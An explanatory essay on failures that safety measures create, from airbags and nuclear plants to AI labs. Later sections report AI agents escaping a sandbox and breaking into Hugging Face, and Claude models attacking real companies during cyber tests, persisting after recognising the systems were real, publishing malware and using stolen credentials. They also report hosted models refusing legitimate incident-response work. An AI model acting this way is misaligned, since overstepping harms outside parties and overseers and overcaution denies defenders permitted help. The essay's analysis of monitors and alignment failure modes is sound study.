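# How AI Safety Measures Can Create New Failures Inside Organizations

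## What counts as a failure created by a safety measure

By early 1997, passenger-side airbags in American cars had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. A bag that inflates fast enough to hold back an adult can kill a small child who sits close to it.

A *safety measure* is any device, rule, process or role that people add to reduce the chance or size of harm. An *induced failure* is one that would not have happened, or not in the same form, without the measure. The 32 deaths are a clear example. Medicine has long used the word "iatrogenic" for injuries caused by the care rather than the illness. The law professor Wiener (1998) applied the word to government regulation in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*. He took the airbag figures from the federal road-safety regulator and listed them with other cases, including hot-water cleaning of oil spills, which can kill marine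 life, and police chases that end in crashes. He meant the list to show how widely the problem occurs, and warned that some of the claims in it are probably exaggerated.

Organizations that build or use artificial intelligence now add safety measures quickly and in large numbers, so they face the same problem.

### The counterfactual test

A failure counts as induced if it would not have occurred without the safety measure. It is easy to misjudge whether a failure meets this test.

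The most common mistake is to blame a safety measure for any failure that follows it. A patient who gets worse after treatment may have been getting worse anyway, and the sickest patients receive the riskiest treatments. To address this problem, trained reviewers in the Harvard Medical Practice Study, Wiener's main evidence, examined more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State under a fixed protocol. They traced an injury to the care itself in 3.7% of hospital stays, and 14% of those injuries were fatal. AI laboratories have far fewer than 30,000 comparable cases. They also tend to put the most safeguards around their most capable models, so incidents and safeguards will occur together whether or not one causes the other.

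The comparison also has to be with what people would actually have done without the measure. If a worker is hurt while removing asbestos from a school, the removal programme is responsible only for the difference in danger between that job and the one the worker would otherwise have held.

A failure counts whether or not anyone was at fault. Careful people can run a well-designed measure exactly as intended and still cause a failure with it. Similarly, 72.3% of the injuries from medical care in the Harvard study involved no error by a physician.

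### Weak measures, costly measures and displaced harm

A safety measure that is too weak does not stop a failure that would have happened anyway. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (Agents are AI systems that act through tools, such as a browser or a command line, instead of only producing text.) OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone. Without the sandbox, the agents would have had even less in their way, so the sandbox did not cause the break-in. The answer may be different for the test itself. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the hack happened during testing, and without the test those agents would have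 had no such task to pursue. Whether a failure would have happened without safety measures can therefore be answered only for a specific measure.

Tests can be weak in the same sense. Evaluations before release do not always predict how a system behaves in the world, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. A hazard that a test misses is an induced failure only if managers release the system because it passed the test and would have held it back without one.

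The money and time that a safety measure takes are separate from the failures it creates. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%, and OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow the release of models. These are real burdens, but a larger computing bill does not in itself hurt anyone. Wiener explains the difference with an example from hospitals. Triage is needed because caring for one patient uses time and supplies that another needs. Iatrogenic injury, which is harm caused by treatment, would remain even if medicine were free and unlimited, because drugs would still have side effects. Some economists convert the cost of regulation into deaths, on the ground that poorer households have shorter lives. Wiener objects to mixing cost with injury, because a measure's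 cost doesn't determine whether it injures people, and even one that is free or saves money can do so.

Displaced harm is harder to separate. Whipple's *Redistributing Risk* (1985) argues that a safety rule can pass a risk from one technology or group of people to another. His example is the pesticide EDB, whose leading substitutes were perhaps no safer and had been studied less. Tumney's *Risk versus risk*, a review of a book by John Graham and Wiener, lists their four names for such effects: risk offset, risk transfer, risk substitution and risk transformation. These differ by whether the new risk is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. Suppose an AI company blocks a dangerous request and the user takes it to a competitor with weaker safeguards. The company's record improves, but the same harm happens elsewhere. That harm would have occurred without the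 block, so it fails the counterfactual test, though the block achieved less than the company's record suggests. If the competitor's system gives the user more dangerous help than the first would have, the measure induced the additional harm.

### Adding up the effects

A measure can induce failures and still be well worth having. To compare the two sides, write

Risk after = (1 − e) × b × R + A

Here R is the original risk, expressed as expected harm over some period, and e is the share of it that the measure removes. The factor b is the change in exposure or behaviour once the measure is in place. It equals 1 if people carry on as before and 1.5 if they expose themselves to the hazard 50% more often. A is the risk that the measure adds, in the same units as R.

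Take R = 10, say ten serious incidents a year, and a measure that stops half of them, so e = 0.5. If nobody changes their behaviour, five incidents remain. If people respond by doing 50% more of the risky activity, the figure is 0.5 × 1.5 × 10 = 7.5, and the total is 7.5 + A. The measure does net harm only if A exceeds 2.5. With unchanged behaviour A would have had to exceed 5, so the bolder conduct has used up half of the margin before the measure has broken anything. At b = 2 the margin is gone and the measure is useless even if it never malfunctions. (Why b might rise at all is a question about how people choose when they feel protected.)

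The formula also distinguishes failures created by a safety measure from problems that resemble them. A measure that does nothing has e = 0, and if b stays at 1 and A at 0, the risk afterwards is still R, so weakness alone cannot increase the risk. The formula does not include money or time. Harm that moves to someone else lowers e, provided that the accounts cover everyone it reaches and not only the organization that adopted the measure.

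Passenger-side airbags saved 164 lives and took 32, a ratio of about five to one, while driver-side airbags saved 1,500 and took 19. Both pairs of figures come from crashes that had already happened, so they cannot show whether drivers with airbags drove differently. They are therefore evidence about e and A, but not b. A favourable total also doesn't settle who should bear the harm, which in this case fell on children.

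Reducing the harm a measure causes (A) sometimes, but not always, means giving up some of its benefit (e). Wiener considers a weaker airbag, which would kill fewer children but save fewer adults, and a "smart" one that would do better on both counts. An organization that finds an induced failure can usually choose either kind of remedy, and scrapping the measure is only the crudest option. Wiener thought that three decades of American risk regulation had almost surely done more good than harm overall, while Whipple held that nobody knew how often risks merely shift.

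The formula is only a bookkeeping device. It treats e and b as separate numbers, but people may relax exactly where the measure does not cover them. A is also hard to estimate if it consists of one rare, very large accident.

### The measures in an AI laboratory

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers might ask it expert biology questions, for instance, or measure how much it helps a novice with a laboratory task. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside testers until recently often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, a testing organization and so an interested party, argues that such late tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

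Developers use the results of evaluations to apply a *safety framework*, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with one, more than double the number at the start of that year. A *risk threshold* in a framework is a level of capability or risk that triggers a stated duty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards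 before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, the duty begins while the model is still in development. These policies change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists five newer versions of the policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, than the one in the comparison, and Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its own.

An *approval gate* is a point where work must stop until a person, a committee or an automated check lets it continue. OpenAI describes large gates between three stages: research, where models run in sandboxes; internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, an internal advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight. Gates can also be small, as when a coding agent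 asks its user for permission to run a command, and a person may get dozens of these requests in a day.

While an agent works, a *monitor* watches it and raises an alert when something looks wrong. The monitor can be a person, but at a large laboratory it is mostly software. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system with several layers. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models then read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can go through the full transcript to decide whether a human should step in. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through this system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. A live case from September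 2026 is better evidence, because OpenAI ran the replay itself and already knew how the incident had unfolded. In the live case, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

A *safety case* is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in older industries, such as nuclear power and railways, have written safety cases for decades, and OpenAI lists them among its new processes.

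Laboratories also bring in outside auditors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organizations in November 2026. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. The auditors' independence is disputed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information on several grounds. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator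 Mowshowitz (2026) thinks well of the assessors but finds that the terms give them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

### Why people fail to foresee the side effects

The classic account of unplanned results is *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a 1936 paper by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. He noted that an unforeseen result need not be bad, and gave five reasons why deliberate acts so regularly have results that nobody planned. People lack knowledge, and often could not get enough of it in time. They make errors, above all by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they do not consider later ones, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may act on a basic value that makes the consequences seem irrelevant. Finally, a public prediction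 can change the behavior of those who hear it in ways that keep it from coming true.

The third reason fits safety work well, because an organization that has just had an accident chooses its new safeguard while preoccupied with preventing a repeat.

Merton wrote mainly about the person who acts, while Wiener puts more weight on how institutions divide up work. In hospitals, the most important source of injury from care appeared to be the failure to share information. For example, one specialist prescribes a drug without learning of an allergy that another specialist already knows about, and the patient is harmed even though both did their assigned jobs. A laboratory with separate teams for evaluation, security and product release can lose information between teams in the same way, though the hospital data don't show how often this happens in laboratories.

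Safety measures can create failures in several ways. A backup system or barrier adds parts that can break, interfere with what was already there, or fail along with it from a shared cause (*common-cause failure*). A test that deliberately provokes dangerous behaviour can do real damage if the behaviour spreads beyond the test. Reviewers who face too many approval requests stop reading them, and two people who check the same work may each rely on the other to catch errors. A monitor with many false alarms trains people to respond slowly or not at all (*alarm fatigue*), while one that usually works leads them to check less themselves (*automation complacency*). Filling in a checklist or safety document can replace the work it is supposed to record. A target or risk threshold encourages people to improve the measured result without improving what it is meant to measure (*gaming*). People who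 feel better protected may take more risk (*risk compensation*). Once an organization has a safety team or an auditor, everyone outside that role may come to see safety as someone else's job.

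## Backup systems and barriers that add new ways to fail

In October 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside Fermi 1, a demonstration nuclear reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant to the core, and part of the core melted. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) takes the case from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who collected many accidents directly caused by safety devices. The reactor's operators repaired it and ran it again in the early 1970s, contrary to the paper's account that the accident permanently disabled it.

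### Perrow's argument

Perrow developed his argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in full in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought that a system is prone to disaster if it combines interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects many others, with little slack in which to stop it. When a system has both, small faults combine and spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he believed that no amount of care would prevent them all.

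A safety device becomes one more part of the system it protects. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs, and adding one part creates another 100. Most of these pairs will never matter, but engineers can't be sure in advance which ones will. Perrow concluded that attempts to make such systems safer tend to make accidents more likely, and that people should not build the most dangerous of them.

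Backup parts also need something to manage them. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) gives the example of an airliner that loses an engine. An electronic supervisor has to detect the failure, cut off the fuel, adjust the rudder and compensate for the lost thrust, and a fault in the supervisor can itself cause an accident. Giving the supervisor a backup does not solve this, because the pair would then need a supervisor too. At some point the design depends on a single component that has to work. Downer also cites research by the political scientist Scott Sagan on the American missile-warning system, where false signals from safety devices and backups nearly started nuclear wars.

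Downer uses a hypothetical aircraft to show how a backup can add more risk than it removes. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten failed engines explodes and destroys the aircraft. If none explodes, the aircraft can fly on any one engine. With a single engine, it crashes on 10% of flights. With two, it crashes on 2.8%, because a crash now requires either an explosion or the failure of both engines. With four, a total loss of power almost never happens, but twice as many engines can explode, so the crash rate rises to 3.9%. Boeing used the same reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines than with four.

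### The reply from high-reliability research

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, answered that some organizations run dangerous systems for long periods with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organizations and studied examples from aircraft carriers, firefighting teams, American air traffic control and electricity grid management. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists what this school recommends. Leaders should put safety first, and the people closest to a danger should have the authority to act on it. Staff should train constantly and study near misses as well as accidents. The school also recommends redundancy, meaning several independent channels for communicating and making decisions.

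In these organizations, people provide much of the redundancy. Members of a navy navigation team share knowledge and have workloads light enough to watch and help each other. Downer points out that people, unlike spare valves, can respond creatively to a fault that no designer expected, as the crew of Apollo 13 did when they patched up their spacecraft with duct tape. But people are also bad at watching a stable system for a very rare failure because they get bored, and they have little practice when the failure comes.

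Dulac and colleagues think the high-reliability researchers studied the wrong systems to refute Perrow. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors, limited handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay flights in bad weather. The high-reliability researchers also wrote that people in these organizations know almost everything technical about their work, which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity.

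They also reject Perrow's pessimism because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered. Engineers can often simplify the design or remove a hazard altogether, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. Plugs that fit only the right socket prevent wiring errors without adding a device to detect them. Such changes leave fewer parts and fewer ways for them to interact.

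A frontier AI laboratory is more like Perrow's systems than a peacetime carrier. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that models are now capable in so many ways that people can lose track of any one of them. A laboratory that does not fully know its own product cannot rely on the record of organizations that knew theirs thoroughly. It can still copy the way air traffic control limits how far a single mistake spreads.

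### Sagan on adding more guards

After the September 11, 2001, attacks, American officials rushed to put more guards around nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure, and described three ways in which redundancy backfires. *Common-cause error* arises because each new guard might be working with the attackers, and one insider could defeat the whole force. *Shirking* occurs when guards put in less effort because they expect their colleagues to do the job. *Overcompensation* is Sagan's term for risk compensation.

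Bunn (2004) agreed in a reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, that guards affect each other's performance, and described more ways that adding guards in a hurry can go wrong. Existing guards may work longer hours and get tired, managers may cut background checks and training to hire quickly, and pressure on profits may hold down pay. Interviews with guards suggested that all of these had happened at some American nuclear plants after 2001.

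But Bunn also found reasons extra guards might make each guard more effective. Some guards told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. A larger force can also assign two people to every critical task. It can survive a traitor more easily too, because one traitor makes little difference among twenty guards but is a serious problem among five who face three attackers.

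Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack and each additional guard lowers everyone's chance by 15 percentage points. If only one guard needs to succeed, two guards do best, stopping 84% of attacks, and six guards stop none. Bunn changed the model so that each new guard multiplies everyone's chance by 0.85 instead of subtracting 15 points. Effectiveness then reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. If the multiplier is 0.95, effectiveness climbs almost to 100% and stays there well beyond fifteen guards.

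These curves imply very different policies, and Bunn knew of no public data showing which is closest to reality. He proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already run, in which both sides carry harmless laser weapons. These exercises would probably understate shirking, because people try harder when they know they are being tested.

A later simulation partly supported Sagan. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, modelled a generic security force as it grew. Common-cause errors could make the larger force less secure, and shirking worsened this effect, but overcompensation did not make the system backfire. Because the simulation started from Sagan's hypotheses, it shows what would follow if they were true, not how often real organizations behave this way. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that an earlier article in *Risk Analysis*,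 the journal that published Sagan's paper, overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy.

Yellman divides related failures into those where one part's failure causes another to fail and those where an outside cause strikes several parts at once. The remedy depends on which kind it is. A stronger engine casing can stop fragments of a broken engine from damaging the rest of an aircraft, but it will not help if every engine is flying through the same cloud of ash.

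### Layers that fail for the same reason

In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The crew glided down out of the cloud, restarted the engines and landed safely. According to Downer, the industry had considered the failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. Confidence in the backups had therefore made the crew's training worse for the case in which the backups failed.

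That confidence came from multiplication. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01%. To allow for common-cause failure, engineers can use

Chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is each safeguard's chance of failing, and β is the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting both. The term βp covers the shared cause, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the chance that both fail together is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 0.11%. That is almost eleven times the 0.01% that simple multiplication gives, although nine-tenths of each safeguard's failures are still independent.

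Adding a third safeguard with the same shared weakness lowers the chance that all of them fail only from 0.11% to 0.10%. Keeping two safeguards and halving β to 0.05 would lower it to 0.06%. Once there are two layers, making them more different can therefore reduce the risk more than adding another layer of the same kind.

Shared causes can be hard to spot. In 1996, the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 produced a number too large for the system to handle, and shut down. Its backup ran identical software and shut down within milliseconds for the same reason, so β was 1 for that fault. The rocket disintegrated 39 seconds into its first flight. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same staff had serviced all three engines and left the same oil seals out of each. AI laboratories that hire the same testing vendor can acquire a common weakness in this way, even if their models have nothing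 else in common.

Engineers try to lower β by having different teams build the backups or by using different methods, such as measuring altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Downer reports experiments in which varied designs were safer than identical copies but less safe than truly independent ones would have been. Teams with similar training tend to find similar solutions, and their products still have to work in the same environment. Measuring β is also very hard in a highly reliable system, because joint failures are too rare to show up in any practical number of tests.

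Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine how far techniques for making AI systems safe are likely to fail together. Several developers describe their approach as defence in depth, which means combining imperfect protections in the hope that at least one will hold. If ten techniques each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time.

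Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. They find the most overlap among the cheapest techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In a common variant, another AI system does the rating. Weak-to-strong generalization uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model. These techniques share five of the seven weaknesses:

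- Capabilities may become too great, or grow too suddenly, for the supervisor to keep up.
- A model may learn early in its training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may lead to bad behaviour in many other areas.
- Judging an answer may be no easier than producing it.
- A model may behave well in training and dangerously in situations that the training did not cover.

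Other techniques have different weaknesses. Dung and Mai suggest combining debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In theory, the pair would cover nearly all seven conditions, but nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model. "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains the world without pursuing goals, avoids most of the shared weaknesses but would probably be much less capable for the foreseeable future. It is the only one of the seven techniques that does not depend on safe behaviour carrying over from training to new situations.

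Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on judgement about how each technique works. They count a weakness whenever it creates a non-negligible chance of failure, so their table cannot supply a value for β. They also leave out monitoring and evaluations, which may fail for different reasons than training does. Even so, a developer that uses all three cheap techniques should not treat them as independent layers. If managers multiply the layers' failure probabilities as though they were independent, and therefore release a system they would otherwise have held back, the overlap has led to an induced failure.

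### Barriers that also stop the rescuer

After September 11, airlines fitted cockpits with reinforced doors that lock from the inside. On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked him out and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The crew had an emergency code for opening the door if the pilots fell unconscious, but anyone in the cockpit could override it with a switch. Designers had included the switch because a hijacker might force a crew member to reveal the code.

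The door worked as designed, and its lock kept out a pilot trying to save the aircraft just as it would have kept out a hijacker. The captain spent part of the roughly ten-minute descent trying to break in, and with an ordinary door he might well have got through in time to stop it.

Within days, the European aviation regulator recommended that airlines keep two crew members in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot stepped out, a flight attendant would usually come in. This measure has side effects too, because the door stays open longer and more people gain access to the controls. In 2016 the regulator let airlines decide for themselves after assessing the risks, and in 2017 Lufthansa, the parent company of Germanwings, dropped the rule, saying it had not made flights safer.

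Safeguards on AI models caused a similar problem in July 2026, when Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The attackers had left a log of more than 17,000 events, and staff first tried to analyze it with leading commercial models hosted by other companies. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from someone carrying it out. Forlini reports from the company's later account that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused "a large part of that work".

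The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run, and did in hours what would usually take days. The safeguards clearly hindered the response, but the disclosure describes no further damage as a result. The switch also had the advantage of keeping the attack data, and the stolen credentials in it, on Hugging Face's own servers. A smaller organization without the hardware or skill to run a large model might have lost much more time.

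Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to choose and test a model of their own before an emergency. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, said that no leading provider offered legitimate responders a verified way around the safeguards.

Such a route would help, but like the emergency code on the cockpit door, it would need careful design. Anyone who stole a responder's login could use it, and stealing credentials was one of the first things OpenAI's agents did inside Hugging Face. A provider could reduce the danger by granting access for one incident at a time and checking requests through a separate channel, though each check would slow responders down.

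### Outages that begin in the reliability system

Software companies publish detailed accounts of their failures, which often involve a protective system. After reading a number of these accounts, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein suggested in *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a person's attempt to fix a minor problem or unexpected behaviour by a subsystem that exists mainly to improve reliability.

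He gives three examples from Amazon's cloud service. In 2012, a program that monitored the health of storage servers gradually used up their memory. In 2015, healthy servers took themselves out of service by following a procedure that was presumably meant to make the system tolerate faults. The 2017 outage began when staff intervened by hand to find out why a billing system was running slowly.

OpenAI's outage of December 11, 2024 closely fits the conjecture. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) reports that the company installed a new telemetry service, which collects measurements of how other systems are running, as part of a push for reliability. OpenAI runs its servers in large clusters controlled by a program called Kubernetes. The new service made every server in a cluster send demanding requests to the part of Kubernetes that administers the cluster, and each request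 took more work in a larger cluster. The combined load overwhelmed this part of Kubernetes in most of the large clusters. Services also needed it to look up each other's network addresses, so they lost contact. All of OpenAI's products failed or ran badly for more than four hours.

The safeguards around this change did not stop it, and one made the problem harder to see. OpenAI had tested the service on a cluster too small to show the effect. Before the rollout, engineers checked how much processing power and memory the service would use, but not how much load it would put on Kubernetes. Servers also kept temporary copies of the addresses they needed, which kept products running for a while after the administrative part of Kubernetes had failed. The rollout continued during that time.

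The alarms went off at 3:13 in the afternoon, three minutes before customers began to notice, and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16. But they could not remove the telemetry service, because it had overloaded the system they needed to remove it. The first cluster recovered only at 4:36, after they had tried several ways of reducing the load at the same time. OpenAI promised an emergency route to the controls, more gradual rollouts, and a design in which products could keep running without the administrative part. The last of these loosens the coupling, as Dulac and colleagues recommend. Hochstein's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) counts the outage as another data point for his conjecture.

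Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers a large share of the world's websites, had a similar failure on November 18, 2025. One of its systems scores incoming traffic to separate bots from human visitors, using a file of traffic features that Cloudflare sends to its whole network every few minutes. A change to database permissions duplicated entries in the file and doubled its size. The software that read the file had a fixed limit on the number of features, partly to control memory use. When the file exceeded that limit, the software crashed and took down many of the sites that relied on it. Engineers at first suspected an attack, and it took about three hours to get most traffic flowing again. The bot filter exists mainly for security, so the case fits a broad version of Hochstein's conjecture better than its exact wording.

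These examples do not show how often protective systems cause outages. Hochstein chose cases that illustrated a pattern he had already noticed, and nobody has counted the causes in a complete set of incidents. Large companies also have so many reliability systems that some would be involved in a fair number of failures by chance.

Hochstein considers such systems a net positive, and they can be one even if the conjecture is right. Suppose a company has 100 outages a year and installs safeguards that prevent 96 of them but cause six new ones. It now has ten outages a year, and the safeguards cause 60% of them. If the company improved the safeguards to prevent 98 outages and they still caused six, that share would rise to 75%.

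## Safety tests that caused real incidents

Evaluators test whether an AI model could carry out a cyberattack by giving it a target and telling it to break in. In one common format, the capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find a piece of secret data, the "flag", in a simulated network. Evaluators usually switch off the classifiers, the filters that stop a released model from helping with attacks, to measure what the model can do without them.

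These choices improve the measurement but make the test more dangerous, because the model has been told to attack and has fewer restraints than any version customers use. The safety of everyone outside the test therefore depends on containment, which means sealing off the test network and monitoring it. If the network isn't fully sealed, a capable model may find the gap before the evaluators do.

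### The turbine test at Chernobyl

The worst accident in nuclear power's history also began with a safety test. In April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine wanted to know whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down after a power failure, until the diesel generators took over. The planners treated the test as an electrical matter, and reactor-safety specialists never properly reviewed it. Operators disconnected the emergency cooling system for the test and blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the last running turbine lost its steam.

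The electricity grid needed Chernobyl's power that afternoon, which delayed the safety test by about nine hours and left it to a night shift that had not prepared for it. The reactor's power then fell far below the planned level. The operators went ahead anyway, although the reactor was unstable. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a design flaw in the control rods briefly strengthened the reaction, and the reactor exploded. Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months.

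In 1992, safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that disconnecting the emergency cooling at Chernobyl had not affected the outcome. They put more blame on the reactor's design than earlier accounts had. Removing a safeguard for a test therefore does not always cause the accident that follows. The more important mistakes at Chernobyl were continuing the test after conditions departed from the plan and relying on a shutdown system with a flaw that the operators did not know about.

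Unlike Chernobyl, the AI incidents of 2026 killed nobody. The evaluators also wanted their models to attack something, whereas the Chernobyl staff wanted their test to run without incident.

### Anthropic's three incidents, and a fourth

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to three organizations. The earliest of these break-ins happened in April. Anthropic reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed a break-in.

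All six runs were capture-the-flag challenges in environments owned by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines did have access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

The models behaved differently once they were online:

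- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, which shared a name with a real company's web domain. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
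- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had treated real systems as part of the exercise, and the prompt had given them a reason to. By the end of August, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had verified that the network was sealed, and no monitor was ready to stop a run in progress.

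Anthropic revised both its count and its explanation in September. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This brought the total to seven runs and meant that one break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

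To learn why the models behaved as they did, Anthropic reran them from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5's behaviour hardly changed when they made it clearer that the network was real, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The internal research model had looked best in July because it stopped by itself, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic now describes two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which favours whatever reading of the evidence lets the task continue, and recklessness in pursuing a narrow goal. It also regrets making strong claims in July about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

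The break-ins were induced failures, because they would not have happened if Anthropic had not commissioned the tests. Whether the tests also exposed a tendency depends on the model. With Opus 4.7, a sentence in the prompt about what was in scope might have prevented most of the harm. With Mythos 5, more of the problem came from the model itself. Even so, Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything, and it found that the classifiers on a released model would have blocked the three main incidents.

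### The testing company that three laboratories shared

OpenAI and Meta had similar incidents with the same vendor, Irregular, making it a source of common-cause failure for three competing laboratories. OpenAI acknowledged, according to The Record, that one of its models had reached the internet from an Irregular test and compromised a website with the same name as the target. Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular evaluation.

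Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's engineers had picked a business name they thought was fictional. They normally check such names against real businesses and websites, but this time the check missed a little-known domain. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation that involves thousands of simulations. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were also hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test contain many attacks, and ordinary monitoring tools flag most of them.

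Irregular also defends internet access in some tests because real attackers use the internet, so a model without it may look less dangerous than it is. This is a serious argument for deliberate, supervised access, but it does not excuse a connection that the customer did not know about.

Critics found the account evasive. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the outlet that a shared root cause does not turn several incidents into one. He also noticed three different explanations for the name: human oversight, the obscurity of the domain, and the possibility that someone registers a matching domain after the test is built. Only the last is a reason to keep rechecking names, as Irregular proposes. Justin Elze of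 the security consultancy TrustedSec said that a testing company should have solved the monitoring problem before selling its services.

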